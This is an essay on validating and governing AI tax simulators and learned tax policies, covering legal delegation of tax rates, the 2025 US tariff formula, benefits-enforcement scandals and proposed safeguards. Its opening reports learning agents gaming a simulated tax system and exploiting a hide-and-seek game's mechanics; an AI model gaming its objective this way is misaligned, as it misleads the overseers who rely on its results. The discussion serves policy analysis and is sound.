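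Learning agents are good at finding loopholes. The simulated taxpayers in The AI Economist learned to game the tax system without being told to look for ways to do so, and Brookings mentions an OpenAI game of hide-and-seek in which agents exploited the game's mechanics in ways its designers had not expected. Such agents also produce false alarms, because they can exploit a mistake in the simulator's code as easily as one in the tax law.

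A false alarm wastes a lawyer's time, but a missed loophole could do far more harm, especially if officials took a clean result as proof that the law was safe and cut back their other checks. For example, if analysts forgot to include partnerships in the simulation, a clean result would not show whether partnerships could exploit a loophole.

A good test would be to hide new loopholes in draft laws and count how many the simulator finds. Tax lawyers and a language model without a simulated economy should get the same drafts, because building one is an expensive way to find loopholes that are obvious from the text. People already catch some flaws through the existing policy process. Nesta, a British innovation charity, cites the 2018/19 extension of the plastic bag charge, which had initially left out small retailers. The simulator would need to find flaws that people miss in this process,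 or find them sooner.

### Finding effects that spread between taxpayers

The Saez formula leaves out knock-on effects like those in the AI Economist's village, and so does a microsimulation model that adjusts each tax record separately.

Suppose a tax increase on 1,000 building contractors would raise $5 million, and each contractor responds by buying $20,000 less from local suppliers. The suppliers lose $20 million in sales. If a third of those sales would have become income taxed at 20%, the government loses about $1.3 million in tax, more than a quarter of the expected gain.

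A simulator could suggest that this might happen, but economists would need other evidence to estimate the size of the effect. They could check whether suppliers' incomes fell more in towns with many contractors after an earlier tax change. The simulator would have succeeded if such studies regularly confirmed the effects it suggested. It would also have to do better than the separate models of the wider economy that governments already use for large reforms.

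Mistakes do more harm here than in the search for loopholes, because nobody can check the simulator's result by reading the law. A study might take months and find nothing, and in the meantime the contractors' trade association could quote the simulated loss in its campaign against the tax. A simulator can also miss a real effect. In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, business owners hardly ever changed their prices, so a tax that worked mainly through prices would have looked harmless.

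### Generating options for economists to check

A planner can also propose tax schedules that economists might not consider, such as one with its highest rates on middle incomes. Economists could run each one through their usual model and discard most of them without much loss.

The planner would be useful if at least one of its tax schedules beat the economists' own when the ministry's model was run with elasticities not used in training. It should also beat a plain computer search. Seven brackets with five possible rates each give 78,125 schedules, so analysts could test all of them on a sample of tax records without any simulated taxpayers.

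A bad option does more harm when it displaces a good one. If twenty tax schedules from the same simulator fill a minister's briefing, they may all share one mistake and leave no room for a better proposal from somebody else. Choosing among them would feel like a real decision to the minister, even though the simulator had already narrowed the options.

### Showing which assumptions matter

Two economists who disagree about the elasticity may still agree about a reform. In the earlier example, top earners made $1.2 million on average and the top bracket started at $400,000. Raising the rate from 40% to 41% brings in more money as long as the elasticity is below 1, so an economist who believes it is 0.25 and one who believes it is 0.5 would both expect the increase to raise money. At a starting rate of 60%, the break-even elasticity is about 0.44, so the first economist would expect a one-point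 increase to raise money and the second would expect it to lose money.

This calculation needs only the Saez formula. Simulators could help when several assumptions interact, for instance when high earners can delay income, move abroad and bargain for higher pay. Analysts could vary these responses together and find the combinations that reverse the conclusion. The exercise succeeds if analysts identify an assumption that researchers can measure, such as how many top earners would leave.

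Simulations can create false confidence if a ministry announces, for example, that a tax raises money in 95% of them when they all leave out the same important response. Publishing the assumptions gives outsiders a chance to notice the omission. In *Transparency in Revenue Estimating*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, asks official estimators to publish the assumptions behind each estimate, including how they expect taxpayers to behave. It was writing about conventional models, but the request makes even more sense for a simulator.

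### Putting learned behaviour inside a microsimulation model

A hybrid would keep the tax records and detailed tax rules of a microsimulation model and replace its short list of reactions with a learned component. It could work like this:

1. The tax calculator works out each person's bill under current law and the proposal, along with what they would keep from another dollar of salary, profit or capital gains.
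2. Researchers train the behavioural component on past reforms and on surveys that follow the same households over time. It learns to predict changes in work, the timing of income and the use of companies.
3. The component changes the incomes in each record in response to the proposal, and the calculator works out the tax again. Some people will have moved into a different bracket, so the two parts repeat this step until the results settle.
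4. If many people change their work or spending, a separate part of the model adjusts wages and prices, and the previous step runs again.
5. Analysts switch off one response at a time and report how much each contributes to the final estimate. They also publish the ordinary model's estimate beside it.

The extra detail could matter even when the revenue estimate barely changes. Suppose the top rate rises from 37% to 45% while the corporate rate stays at 21%, and consider company owners who each take a salary of $1 million. With an elasticity of 0.25, the ordinary model predicts that the average owner reports about $32,000 less, which costs the government about $14,300. A hybrid might instead predict that one owner in five leaves $300,000 in the company, an average of $60,000 per owner. The government at first loses 24 cents of each dollar left in the company, or $14,400 per owner. The two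 losses are nearly equal, but legislators could see from the second estimate that narrowing the gap between the two rates could recover the money.

*ADAGE* (2025) is a partial precedent. Its simulator, in which both households and the government learn, is based on *TaxAI*, which builds on a standard economic model of households that save in case their income falls. The learned taxes produced much higher welfare than no taxes, and households worked less. A conventional official estimate could not show this outcome because it holds total output fixed. The system used a simple tax formula instead of a real tax code, and *TaxAI* warns that its own work "must not be rashly applied to the real world".

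The biggest obstacle is a shortage of evidence for the second step. Researchers can separate the dozen kinds of response in a component only if they have enough past reforms to study, and most countries have had only a few large ones with good records. Even with survey data on real households, Mi and colleagues had little success predicting changes in working hours. A hybrid with two or three well-measured responses might therefore predict revenue better than one with twelve.

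### Current projects and the evidence behind them

Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* uses AI agents to compare 24 policies and covers scenarios from mild disruption of the job market to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends a negative income tax as a "least regret" strategy, supported by targeted industrial policy.

In decision theory, a policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best available policy in the same scenario. One common method is to choose the policy whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. The scores below are invented to show how this works.

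| Policy | Mild disruption | Severe disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 70 | **15** |
| C | 50 | 80 | 50 |

Policy B scores close to the best policy in every scenario, though it is never the best itself. This method of choosing is sensible when nobody knows which scenario will happen, provided the scores are about right. If B's true score under mild disruption were 40, its largest regret would be 60 and the method would select C instead.

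The case for the paper's recommendation therefore depends on how well AI agents can score policies, and no test of this appears in its abstract. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), two economists who developed their own scenarios for AI and the US economy, also conclude that policies that work well across scenarios would be especially valuable. Their conclusion supports the general approach, but it isn't evidence that the agents' scores are accurate.

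The negative income tax allows a partial test of the simulators. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 would receive $7,000, and the payment would reach zero at earnings of $24,000. The main uncertainty is how much less people would work if they kept only half of what they earned. The US ran several large experiments on this between 1968 and 1982, and researchers could check whether the simulated agents predict the results. However, the agents' underlying models were probably trained on accounts of those experiments, and no experiment can reproduce an economy with almost no human work.

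Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, economists at Google DeepMind, also wrote *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay that judges eleven policies on welfare, people's agency, feasibility and durability across scenarios. The DeepMind Institute, which published it, describes its essays as conversation starters and not Google's official view. It is reasonable to treat the recommendation as a conversation starter until somebody tests the method.

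The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Simulations with AI* describes a project with a better validation plan. Its researchers compare simulated behaviour with expert judgement, past outcomes and, where possible, live data. They say they don't aim to replace human judgement. The project covers subjects such as consumer expectations and financial fragility, so its results won't directly show whether simulated taxpayers are realistic.

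Laura Gilbert, a former director of the British government's Incubator for AI, makes a broader case for new policymaking tools in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026). She argues that policies usually fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws. Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service, launched in 2014, which paid private companies according to results. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

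Tax data also arrive late, as the Congressional Budget Office's two-year wait shows, so a tool that found flaws before a law passed could be valuable. But the probation example is evidence that the existing process can fail, not that AI would have done better. Probation staff had objected to the reform, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. Ministers ignored these warnings and would probably have ignored a simulator's too.

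Gilbert's other advice is more directly useful for validation. In the podcast series AI Pioneers, she said the Incubator built trust partly by sharing its code, evaluations and failures. She also told Rutkowska, in *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*, that governments should start with the problem, not the technology. Sometimes that would mean not using a simulator. The two US models differ on capital gains, for example, and newer tax records would probably do more to settle the disagreement than simulating taxpayers who learn.

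## Who may set a tax and who answers when it is wrong

In a democracy, a recommended tax rate normally becomes law only if an elected legislature enacts it. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal for the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent. American colonists later rebelled against taxes set by a Parliament in which they had no representatives, and the US Constitution gave Congress the power to tax. France's constitution requires tax rates to be set by statute, and British income tax lapses every year unless Parliament renews it.

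People must pay a tax whether or not they agree to it, so their elected representatives consent on their behalf. Voters who dislike the result can vote those representatives out. A fixed tax schedule learned in a simulation fits this arrangement easily, because legislators can amend it and vote on it like any other. The difficulty starts when the legislature lets an agency, a formula or a planner set the rates afterwards.

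### How much a legislature can hand over

In the US, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a clear policy to pursue and limits on the agency's authority. The most useful recent precedent for taxes is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a charge on phone companies that funds cheaper service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), not Congress, sets the rate each quarter by dividing the programme's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. In early 2022, companies owed 25.2% of their expected revenue.

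A campaign group argued that this was a tax, so Congress had to fix a rate or a cap. Six of the nine justices disagreed. They pointed out that a law with a cap could still give an agency almost unlimited power, and that a law could restrict an agency tightly without using numbers. This law required contributions "sufficient" to fund the programme, so the FCC could collect neither more nor less than the programme needed.

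The Court also allowed a private company to prepare the figures, because they are only advice that the FCC can revise. A ministry could use a planner on the same terms. But the FCC has just 14 days to make changes before the rate counts as approved. The legal question is whether officials could overrule the calculation, not whether they ever examine it, so a tool can be legally advisory even when officials leave the decision to it in practice.

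No court has decided whether Congress could hand over the setting of income tax rates in this way. An instruction to "maximise equality times productivity" is arguably more precise than "sufficient". But the phone charge covers the cost of one defined programme, while income tax rates affect who pays for nearly everything the government does.

### The case for letting an agency set rates

Hines and Logue (2015), in *Delegating Tax*, ask why Congress lets agencies make rules on medicines, air pollution and workplace safety but has never let one set income tax rates. They cite a study of federal laws from 1947 to 1992 that found tax laws gave agencies less discretion than laws in any of 53 other policy areas.

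Their case rests partly on expertise and speed, since an agency can react to a recession faster than Congress can pass a law. They also argue that Congress sometimes can't do what most of its members want. In the late 1980s, members broadly agreed that the country had too many military bases, but nobody wanted to vote to close one at home. Congress created a commission to list bases for closure. Once the President approved the list, it took effect unless Congress blocked it within 45 days. Tax breaks pose a similar problem, because many members would like fewer of them but each has some to defend.

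Hines and Logue suggest several ways to delegate rates:

- In a recession, the Treasury or the Federal Reserve could cut every rate by up to a tenth for six to eighteen months. Under current law, that could lower the top rate from 37% to 33.3% and the bottom rate from 10% to 9%.
- Congress could decide how the tax burden should fall on different income groups, and the agency would find the rates that best achieve this.
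- Congress could write a formula under which rates fall automatically once unemployment passes, say, 7.5%. Hines and Logue doubt that anyone could choose the right formula in advance.

A planner would be most useful for finding rates that achieve a distribution chosen by Congress, which would leave the decision about fairness to legislators. The automatic formula is a limited precedent for enacting a neural network. Hines and Logue call a formula written by Congress a form of nondelegation, because Congress has made the choice itself. Members who enact a network can't tell what rates it will produce, so they haven't made the choice in any meaningful sense.

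Critics of delegating tax rates to an agency object that it may do things Congress never wanted, and that voters won't know whom to blame. Hines and Logue partly accept the point about blame but also count it as an advantage, since members of Congress could close military bases only because they could deflect responsibility for the list of closures. Delegation also removes rates from political bargaining, so conservatives who might accept a tax increase in return for spending cuts couldn't make that deal. And a President with influence over the agency might cut taxes just before an election.

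Their main reply is that environmental rules also shift large costs between groups, and that Congress can always take its power back. But a joint resolution reversing a rate needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so a President who liked the agency's tax cut could keep it in force against the wishes of most members.

The argument also depends heavily on who receives the power. Hines and Logue trust agencies partly because their staff have professional reputations to protect, publish drafts and respond to comments. None of this is true of a planner, so the argument supports giving expert officials a planner to use, but not replacing them with one. It is most convincing for small, temporary cuts that treat every bracket alike, and much less so for a program that redesigns the whole schedule each year.

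### Laws that contain a learning algorithm

Cuéllar and Huq consider laws in which the algorithm is itself the legal rule. One of their examples is a pollution limit that a reinforcement learning program keeps recalculating as factories and their customers change their behaviour. The tax equivalent would be delegated use written into statute, with a planner resetting the rates from the latest tax returns.

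They see three advantages in such a law. It forces legislators to state their goal precisely, can respond to new information without another vote, and leaves less room for officials who disagree with the legislature to undermine its aims. But legislators then have to trust the people who write the program and choose its data, and lobbyists would have a strong reason to try to influence those people.

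The drawback is that the enacting majority's choices may outlast it. Suppose a majority in 2027 passes a law under which a planner maximises equality times productivity. By 2035, voters have elected members who mostly want a different goal but can't agree on which one. With an ordinary tax schedule, accountants would probably have found ways around it by then and revenue would have fallen short, so the parties would have to negotiate a new one. The planner adjusts taxes in response to these changes, so there is less pressure to negotiate, and it continues to use new data to maximise the goal set in 2027. Cuéllar and Huq call this risk "the dead hand of the past".

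All laws bind later legislatures until somebody repeals them, so this is a difference of degree. Cuéllar and Huq also suggest that such a law could help voters, because it raises the stakes of the original vote, when the public is paying most attention. That would be a good argument if voters could foresee the rates, but a planner would set them after the vote and might keep doing so for many years. The continuously optimising state that Mökander and Schroeder imagine would have the same problem.

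### The US tariff formula of April 2025

The closest real case to a badly checked learned tax is a set of tariffs that involved no planner. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs of 10% to 50% on imports from nearly every country. He described them as "reciprocal", at about half of what each country charged the US through its own tariffs and other trade barriers.

The journalist James Surowiecki soon worked out that the rates came from trade deficits instead. In an example from Fortune (2025), the US bought $605.8 billion of goods from the European Union and had a deficit of $235.6 billion, about 39% of those imports. Half of that, rounded up, is 20%, the tariff the EU received. Countries with a small deficit or none received 10%.

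The White House objected to this description. Its spokesman Kush Desai insisted that "we literally calculated tariff and non-tariff barriers", according to Dawn's *The questionable math behind Trump’s reciprocal tariffs* (2025). The administration then published its formula, which Regfollower reproduces:

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

- Δτ is the increase in the tariff that would remove the trade deficit with a country.
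- x is US exports to that country, and m is US imports from it.
- ε is the elasticity of imports, the percentage change in imports when their price rises by one percent. The administration used 4. (The true sign is negative, as is x − m when there is a deficit, so the tariff comes out positive.)
- φ is the share of a tariff that passes into import prices. The administration used 0.25.

With these values, a tariff of 10% raises import prices by 2.5% and reduces imports by four times as much, or 10%. Removing the EU deficit would take a tariff of about 39%, which the administration halved. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explained that the two Greek letters have no effect because 4 times 0.25 is 1. The published formula therefore gives the deficit divided by imports, as Surowiecki had said.

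### One disputed number

Two days after the announcement, the economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger identified a mistake in φ. In *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), published by AEI, the conservative think tank where they work, they argue that the value should have been 0.945. φ should measure how much a tariff raises the price importers pay, which is almost the full amount of the tariff. The administration had used the effect on shop prices, which is smaller. The research it cited, by Alberto Cavallo and colleagues, clearly separates the two. Cavallo said it wasn't clear how the government had used his findings, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025).

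With φ at 0.945, a 10% tariff would cut imports by about 38% instead of 10%, so a much smaller tariff would close the same gap. Corinth and Veuger calculated that Lesotho's rate would fall from 50% to 13.2% and Vietnam's from 46% to 12.2%. Of the 57 countries and territories in their table, 45 would have dropped to the 10% minimum, which did not come from the formula.

The other elasticity was uncertain too. The administration's own explanation mentioned recent evidence that it is near 2 in the long run. For Vietnam, the possible combinations give very different tariffs:

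| | φ = 0.25 | φ = 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 46% (announced) | 12.2% |
| ε = 2 | 92% | 24.3% |

Even with φ corrected, the formula is unsound. Corinth and Veuger see no basis for it in economic theory or trade law, since deficits also depend on investment flows, geography and what each country is good at producing. LAist finds some economic logic in it, because tariffs do raise prices and reduce imports. But the formula treats bananas, oil and computers alike. The National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, notes that several countries' rates change considerably when the formula uses a five-year average of trade data instead of a single year.

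Officials also seem to have done little checking. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that South Korea's tariff was 25% on the board the President displayed and 26% in the annex to his order. The tariff list included the uninhabited Heard and McDonald Islands.

### Did the formula come from a chatbot?

Soon after the announcement, people on X asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an "easy" way to put the US on "an even playing field", and all four gave answers that involved dividing the deficit by trade. Dawn reported that The Verge, a technology site, tried similar questions and got a version of the formula from all four. TMZ's *Theories Swirl White House Used A.I. to Calculate Newest Tariffs* (2025) reports that Grok's answer included a warning about retaliation and higher costs for US consumers.

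None of this proves that officials used a chatbot. The chatbots were asked for something easy, and an official with a spreadsheet could have reached the same answer by dividing one published number by another. Fortune (2025) called AI the "best guess so far". Alpert (2025), in *Is the US Government handing its tariff decision making to AI?*, treats the match as a reason for alarm but offers no direct evidence either. He worked in the Biden-Harris administration, so he isn't a neutral observer.

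The administration is responsible for the formula whether or not a chatbot wrote the first draft. It published the formula under its own name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended it on television the next morning. Officials chose to use the formula, and they could have found the mistake in φ by reading the research they cited.

### What the courts decided

The formula didn't constrain the President for long. A week after the announcement, he suspended the rates above 10% for countries other than China. After China retaliated, he raised its rate from 34% to 84%, and a day later to 125%.

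The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Lower courts had already ruled against them. The President had relied on a 1977 emergency law that lets him "regulate" imports. The justices held, by six votes to three, that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, so the law authorises no tariffs. Three justices in the majority added that Congress would have to delegate such an important power clearly. They noted that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it usually sets caps and time limits and requires steps such as an investigation or a public hearing.

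The tariffs would have been unlawful whatever the value of φ, even with perfect economics behind them. A lawful tariff could have gone ahead with the same mistake. On the day of the ruling, the President ordered a temporary import surcharge under a 1974 law, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The law caps such surcharges at 15% and 150 days. These caps limit the damage from a wrong number, even though nobody has to prove that the number is right.

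By the end of July 2026, the government had refunded about $100 billion of the $166 billion it had collected under the emergency law, according to *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026). The money went to the importers who had paid the tariffs. Balls & Strikes, a legal site critical of the Court, complained in *The Supreme Court Blocked Trump's Tariffs* (2026) that shoppers who had paid higher prices received nothing. It is much harder for a government to find everyone who bore the cost of a tax than to refund whoever paid it. The same would be true of an income tax that reduced somebody's wages or their employer's sales.

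The case is a useful warning about learned policies mainly because the formula was simple. It had two adjustable numbers, and a mistake in one inflated the calculated rates almost fourfold. Outsiders found it in two days because they could read the whole formula and look up the source. A tax simulator has far more settings, and a small error can matter there too, as Zhao and colleagues found when they slightly changed their simulated taxpayers' preferences. A mistake like that could go unnoticed for years in a program that few people can run.

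The tariffs also took effect without outside review, because the President read the emergency law as requiring none. The critics' correction was right, but no official had to respond to it before importers started paying the tariffs.

### When the law requires reasons

US agencies generally have to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and explain their final decision. A court can strike the rule down if the explanation is inadequate. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Congress has no similar duty when it passes a tax, and courts will uphold almost any rate that could serve a legitimate purpose. The President's own orders are also exempt from the procedure that binds agencies.

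Congress could therefore enact a planner's seven rates without owing anyone a legal explanation for them. If it let the Treasury set the same rates, the Treasury would have to explain them, and the reasons for individual rates are hard to get from a planner. Hines and Logue expected judges to be lenient, because courts in 2015 deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, although agencies keep whatever discretion Congress clearly gives them.

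Judges accept complicated models from agencies that describe their assumptions and respond to criticism. A ministry could probably meet that standard for its simulator as a whole, but probably not for each tax rate it recommends.

### Two scandals in benefits enforcement

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A risk-scoring program that used nationality as an input helped choose whom to check. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found fault with ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office.

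Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic instead of machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while claiming benefits. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If they had correctly reported no income while unemployed, the system could calculate that they owed money, and they had to prove otherwise. The government eventually dropped more than A$1.7 billion of debts against over 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law.

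Both cases concern how officials treated individuals under existing rules, so they offer little evidence about whether a planner would choose good tax rates. Setting a tax schedule doesn't involve accusing anyone of fraud or singling out a nationality. The officials' behavior is still relevant, because they continued despite warnings and relied on a calculation without properly checking its legal or factual basis. The Dutch case also shows that a legislature can share the blame, since parliament had passed the harsh repayment rules.

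A bad tax schedule would in one respect be harder to challenge than the Australian debts, which claimants could prove wrong with payslips. Every tax bill could be calculated correctly under a bad schedule, so no taxpayer could prove the error from their own records. The error would appear only in totals, such as missing revenue or fewer people in work, and officials could plausibly blame those on the economy.

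### Who would answer for a bad learned policy

Suppose a ministry adopts a planner's schedule with a low top rate, and revenue falls $20 billion short because the simulated high earners were too sensitive to tax. Four groups had a hand in it:

- The developer built the simulator. It might owe damages for a coding error or for hiding a known flaw, depending on its contract. A developer that published its assumptions and warned against real use, as the AI Economist team did, would have a good defence.
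- The ministry's analysts chose the data and the elasticities, and had the best chance of catching the mistake. They could fairly reply that the minister picked the goal and the deadline.
- The minister decided to propose the schedule. In a parliamentary system, the minister has to answer questions about it and may have to resign, but can claim to have followed expert advice.
- The legislature passed the law. Its members can claim that they relied on the minister, and voters will judge them on many other things as well.

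Each excuse is partly true, so a serious mistake can end with nobody responsible. The courts wouldn't help much either. Importers got their tariff payments back because the President had no authority to impose the tariffs, not because the rates were wrong. If a legislature lawfully passes a foolish tax, people generally have to pay it until somebody changes the law.

The minister and the legislature should bear most of the responsibility, because they had the authority to reject the policy. Cuéllar and Huq argue that public accountability requires some people to accept responsibility for the state's use of force and face consequences such as lost income or a damaged reputation. A program has no income or reputation to lose. Cuéllar and Huq warn that officials could use an algorithm as a "shield" against this accountability.

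### Rigging a model and hiding behind it

Zheng and colleagues warned in 2020 that someone could manipulate a larger future version of the AI Economist to increase inequality, then cite its results to avoid responsibility. They also noted that leaving communities or groups of workers out of a simulation could bias its recommendations, intentionally or not.

Someone could rig a tax simulator without changing its code. If they wanted a lower top rate, they could choose a high elasticity from the published range and cite respectable studies for it. They could also pick a goal that favors lower rates, or rerun the training twenty times and keep the result they liked, since the rates vary somewhat from run to run.

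An economist with a spreadsheet can do all of this too, and people have long commissioned studies to support decisions they had already made. The tariff formula may be an example. Alpert considers it reverse-engineered, and its two elasticities cancel exactly, which is suspicious, though they could simply be round numbers. A simulator makes such a result harder to challenge because outsiders have more settings to check and may lack the computing power to repeat the training. Saying that an AI found the best tax also sounds more impartial than saying that someone chose an elasticity of 0.5.

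### Results or procedure?

Several experiments suggest that people care how a tax is chosen, apart from its effects. This is evidence against a reply that supporters of learned policies could make, that most people care only about what a tax does and might forgive the procedure if a planner made nearly everyone better off.

The economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had groups play a game in which each player does better by leaving cooperation to the others. The players voted on whether to introduce a fine for not cooperating, but sometimes a computer made the choice regardless of the vote. The same fine produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The researchers allowed for how each person had voted, so the difference doesn't just reflect cooperative people voting for fines.

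A 1993 experiment by James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee was closer to taxation. Players reported an income and paid tax on it, and could cheat. They paid more of what they owed when their group had voted on how to spend the money than when the experimenters imposed the same spending. The choice of programme also mattered, since compliance was lowest when the experimenters imposed one that players disliked.

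In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about different ways of making EU budget decisions, with politicians, an AI system or both together in charge. People tended to see decisions by the AI system alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians worked with the system as when politicians decided alone, but they thought citizens had more of a say without the system.

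These are small stakes and hypothetical questions, and opinions of AI may have changed a good deal since 2020. In the Google DeepMind experiments, people played under a learned redistribution rule and one of several alternatives, and most then voted for the learned rule. So people don't reject a rule just because a program found it, at least when they can try it before voting. With a national income tax, they could usually vote but not try it first.

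## Safeguards for using learned policies in tax design

A government should ask for more evidence the more directly a tax simulator's output affects people's tax bills, because a simulator can do far more harm in a tax code than in a research note. It could set different tests for four uses.

| Use | What the ministry must show first | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | The goal and assumptions in writing, and similar results from repeated training runs | The ministry's own analysts |
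| Advising on a bill | A successful back-test, similar results from other models and goals, and a reason for the rates that doesn't depend on the simulator | An independent fiscal body and outside researchers, then the legislature |
| Setting rates within limits fixed by law | Everything required for advising on a bill, plus acceptable results from the most extreme rates the law allows | The fiscal body before every change, with a right for the legislature to block it |
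| Changing rates continuously | Everything required for setting rates within limits, plus evidence that the planner still works when real taxpayers know its rules and try to influence it | A permanent regulator, the courts and the legislature |

Using a learned policy to explore ideas or advise on a bill is advisory use, while letting it set rates within limits or change them continuously is delegated use. A ministry that adopts a planner's rates without review should have to meet the tests for delegated use.

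Suppose a law lets a planner move each of seven rates up to two percentage points above or below the rate the legislature chose. Before the vote, analysts could use an ordinary model to test all 128 schedules in which every rate is at its upper or lower limit. If legislators would reject any of these schedules, the limits are too wide. This is a minimum check, because the worst schedule could lie between the limits.

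Evidence for letting a learned policy adjust taxes continuously would have to come from experiments on real tax bills, which is a good reason not to allow that use for now. No simulator currently seems to qualify even for advising on tax legislation, because none is known to have passed a back-test.

Official microsimulation models don't face such strict tests, though ministries should back-test them too. Learned policies need strict tests more because a planner searching for the highest score is more likely than a person to pick a tax schedule whose harm the model underestimates.

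### Checks before a vote

Publishing the code, data and goal lets outsiders repeat the work and look for mistakes, rigged settings and hidden value judgements. Economists repeated the work behind the 2025 US tariff formula and looked for mistakes in it. Zheng and colleagues ask for inspectable code and full transparency in any policy built on economic simulations. Before releasing their own code, they had a law dean and an AI specialist from the World Economic Forum assess the ethical risks. The reviewers considered whether the research was safe to publish, a much easier question than whether its tax rates would work.

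Tax records are confidential, so a ministry would have to publish artificial records with similar statistics, or let approved researchers use the real ones in a secure facility. Publication also makes the rules easier to game. An accountant with a copy of the simulator could train simulated clients to avoid a draft tax. The ministry can reduce this risk for a fixed schedule by closing the loopholes it knows about before it releases the code. The problem is permanent for a planner that resets rates. If its published rule cuts the top rate by a percentage point whenever top incomes fall by 2%, high earners know how much income to delay. Secrecy would be worse, because large firms, but not small ones, could probably work out the rule from past decisions.

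The ministry could register the simulator, its prediction and a pass mark with the fiscal body before anyone compares the prediction with what happened. This would stop researchers adjusting the simulator until it passes a back-test. If it failed, they would have to test the repaired version on a different reform. The main weakness is that most countries would soon run out of well-documented reforms to use as tests. Passing a test on a three-point change is also weak evidence that a simulator can predict the effects of a fifteen-point one.

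Testing a tax schedule in several models and scoring it under several goals guards against rates that depend on one questionable assumption. Training the planner against the worst plausible response to its taxes offers similar protection within a single simulator. But five models that all leave out migration will agree and could all be wrong. Building several models also costs money, and analysts could pick the ones that support the minister's position.

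The ministry could pay tax lawyers and accountants for each legal way they find to avoid the draft tax, to uncover responses that every model leaves out. It may struggle to pay them enough. If a loophole would save clients $50 million a year and an adviser could charge them 10% of that, a $100,000 reward will not persuade the adviser to report it. Retired practitioners and academics might be easier to recruit. Economists would still have to estimate how many people would use each loophole.

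A ministry shouldn't be the only judge of its own simulator. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility already scrutinises the government's estimates of what tax measures will raise or cost, but the law that created the office bars it from considering the effects of alternative policies. Unless Parliament changed that law, the office could check the revenue estimate for a learned tax schedule but couldn't tell Parliament that a simpler one would do just as well. Any fiscal body would also need staff who can train and inspect these systems, and technology companies can usually pay them more.

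### Limits on the tax itself

Legislators who vote on a fixed schedule know which rates they are choosing. The rates can't respond to a recession without another vote, but there is little evidence that planners gain much by changing rates from year to year. Amendments cause more trouble because the tests of the original schedule don't apply to the amended one. If legislators change two of the seven rates, the fiscal body has to repeat the tests before the final vote.

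A cap on yearly changes in tax rates limits the damage from a mistake and keeps rates closer to those for which economists have evidence. A cap of two points a year still allows a rise of 20 points over ten years, so the law needs an overall limit as well. Gradual increases also delay the benefits of a good reform. Someone who knows the rate will rise every January for five years also has a reason each December to bring a bonus forward.

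Expiry dates address the risk that a bad tax stays in force because nobody can assemble a majority to repeal it. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on the language models that US agencies buy, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lapses after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. A tax should instead need a vote to continue, because otherwise one official could extend it indefinitely. Expiry dates also create uncertainty, and people who expect the rate to fall will delay income until it does, so a temporary tax raises less than a permanent one would.

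Monitoring works best with a reversal rule that states in advance which results would end the tax. Without one, officials can blame every disappointing figure on the economy. But revenue varies for many reasons, so a strict rule might end a good tax after a recession. High earners could also delay income to trigger the reversal. The rule should therefore use several years of data and require the fiscal body to separate delayed income from lost income.

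### What existing rules cover

The main rules on government AI in the EU, the US and the UK focus on decisions that affect particular people. None seems to require a back-test, a published goal or a reversal rule for a simulator that helps design a tax.

The European Union's *AI Act* reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that stand-alone systems count only if their intended use is on an exhaustive list, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Tax design is not among them. The list includes systems that decide whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, but the draft excludes tax remission. It also includes some law enforcement systems, but the Act excludes systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings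 from that category.

A negative income tax is harder to classify because the draft counts minimum income payments as essential benefits. A program that decided how much one household should receive might therefore be high-risk, but a simulator that only proposed the national rate at which payments shrink as income rises would probably not be.

The European Commission also says that human involvement doesn't change whether a system's intended use is on the list. The Act's classification of a tax planner therefore doesn't depend on whether the planner advises officials or sets taxes itself. A planner that reset a whole country's tax rates every month without human review would apparently fall outside the high-risk category, as would one that a ministry used for brainstorming. This reading is uncertain, since the Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice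 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

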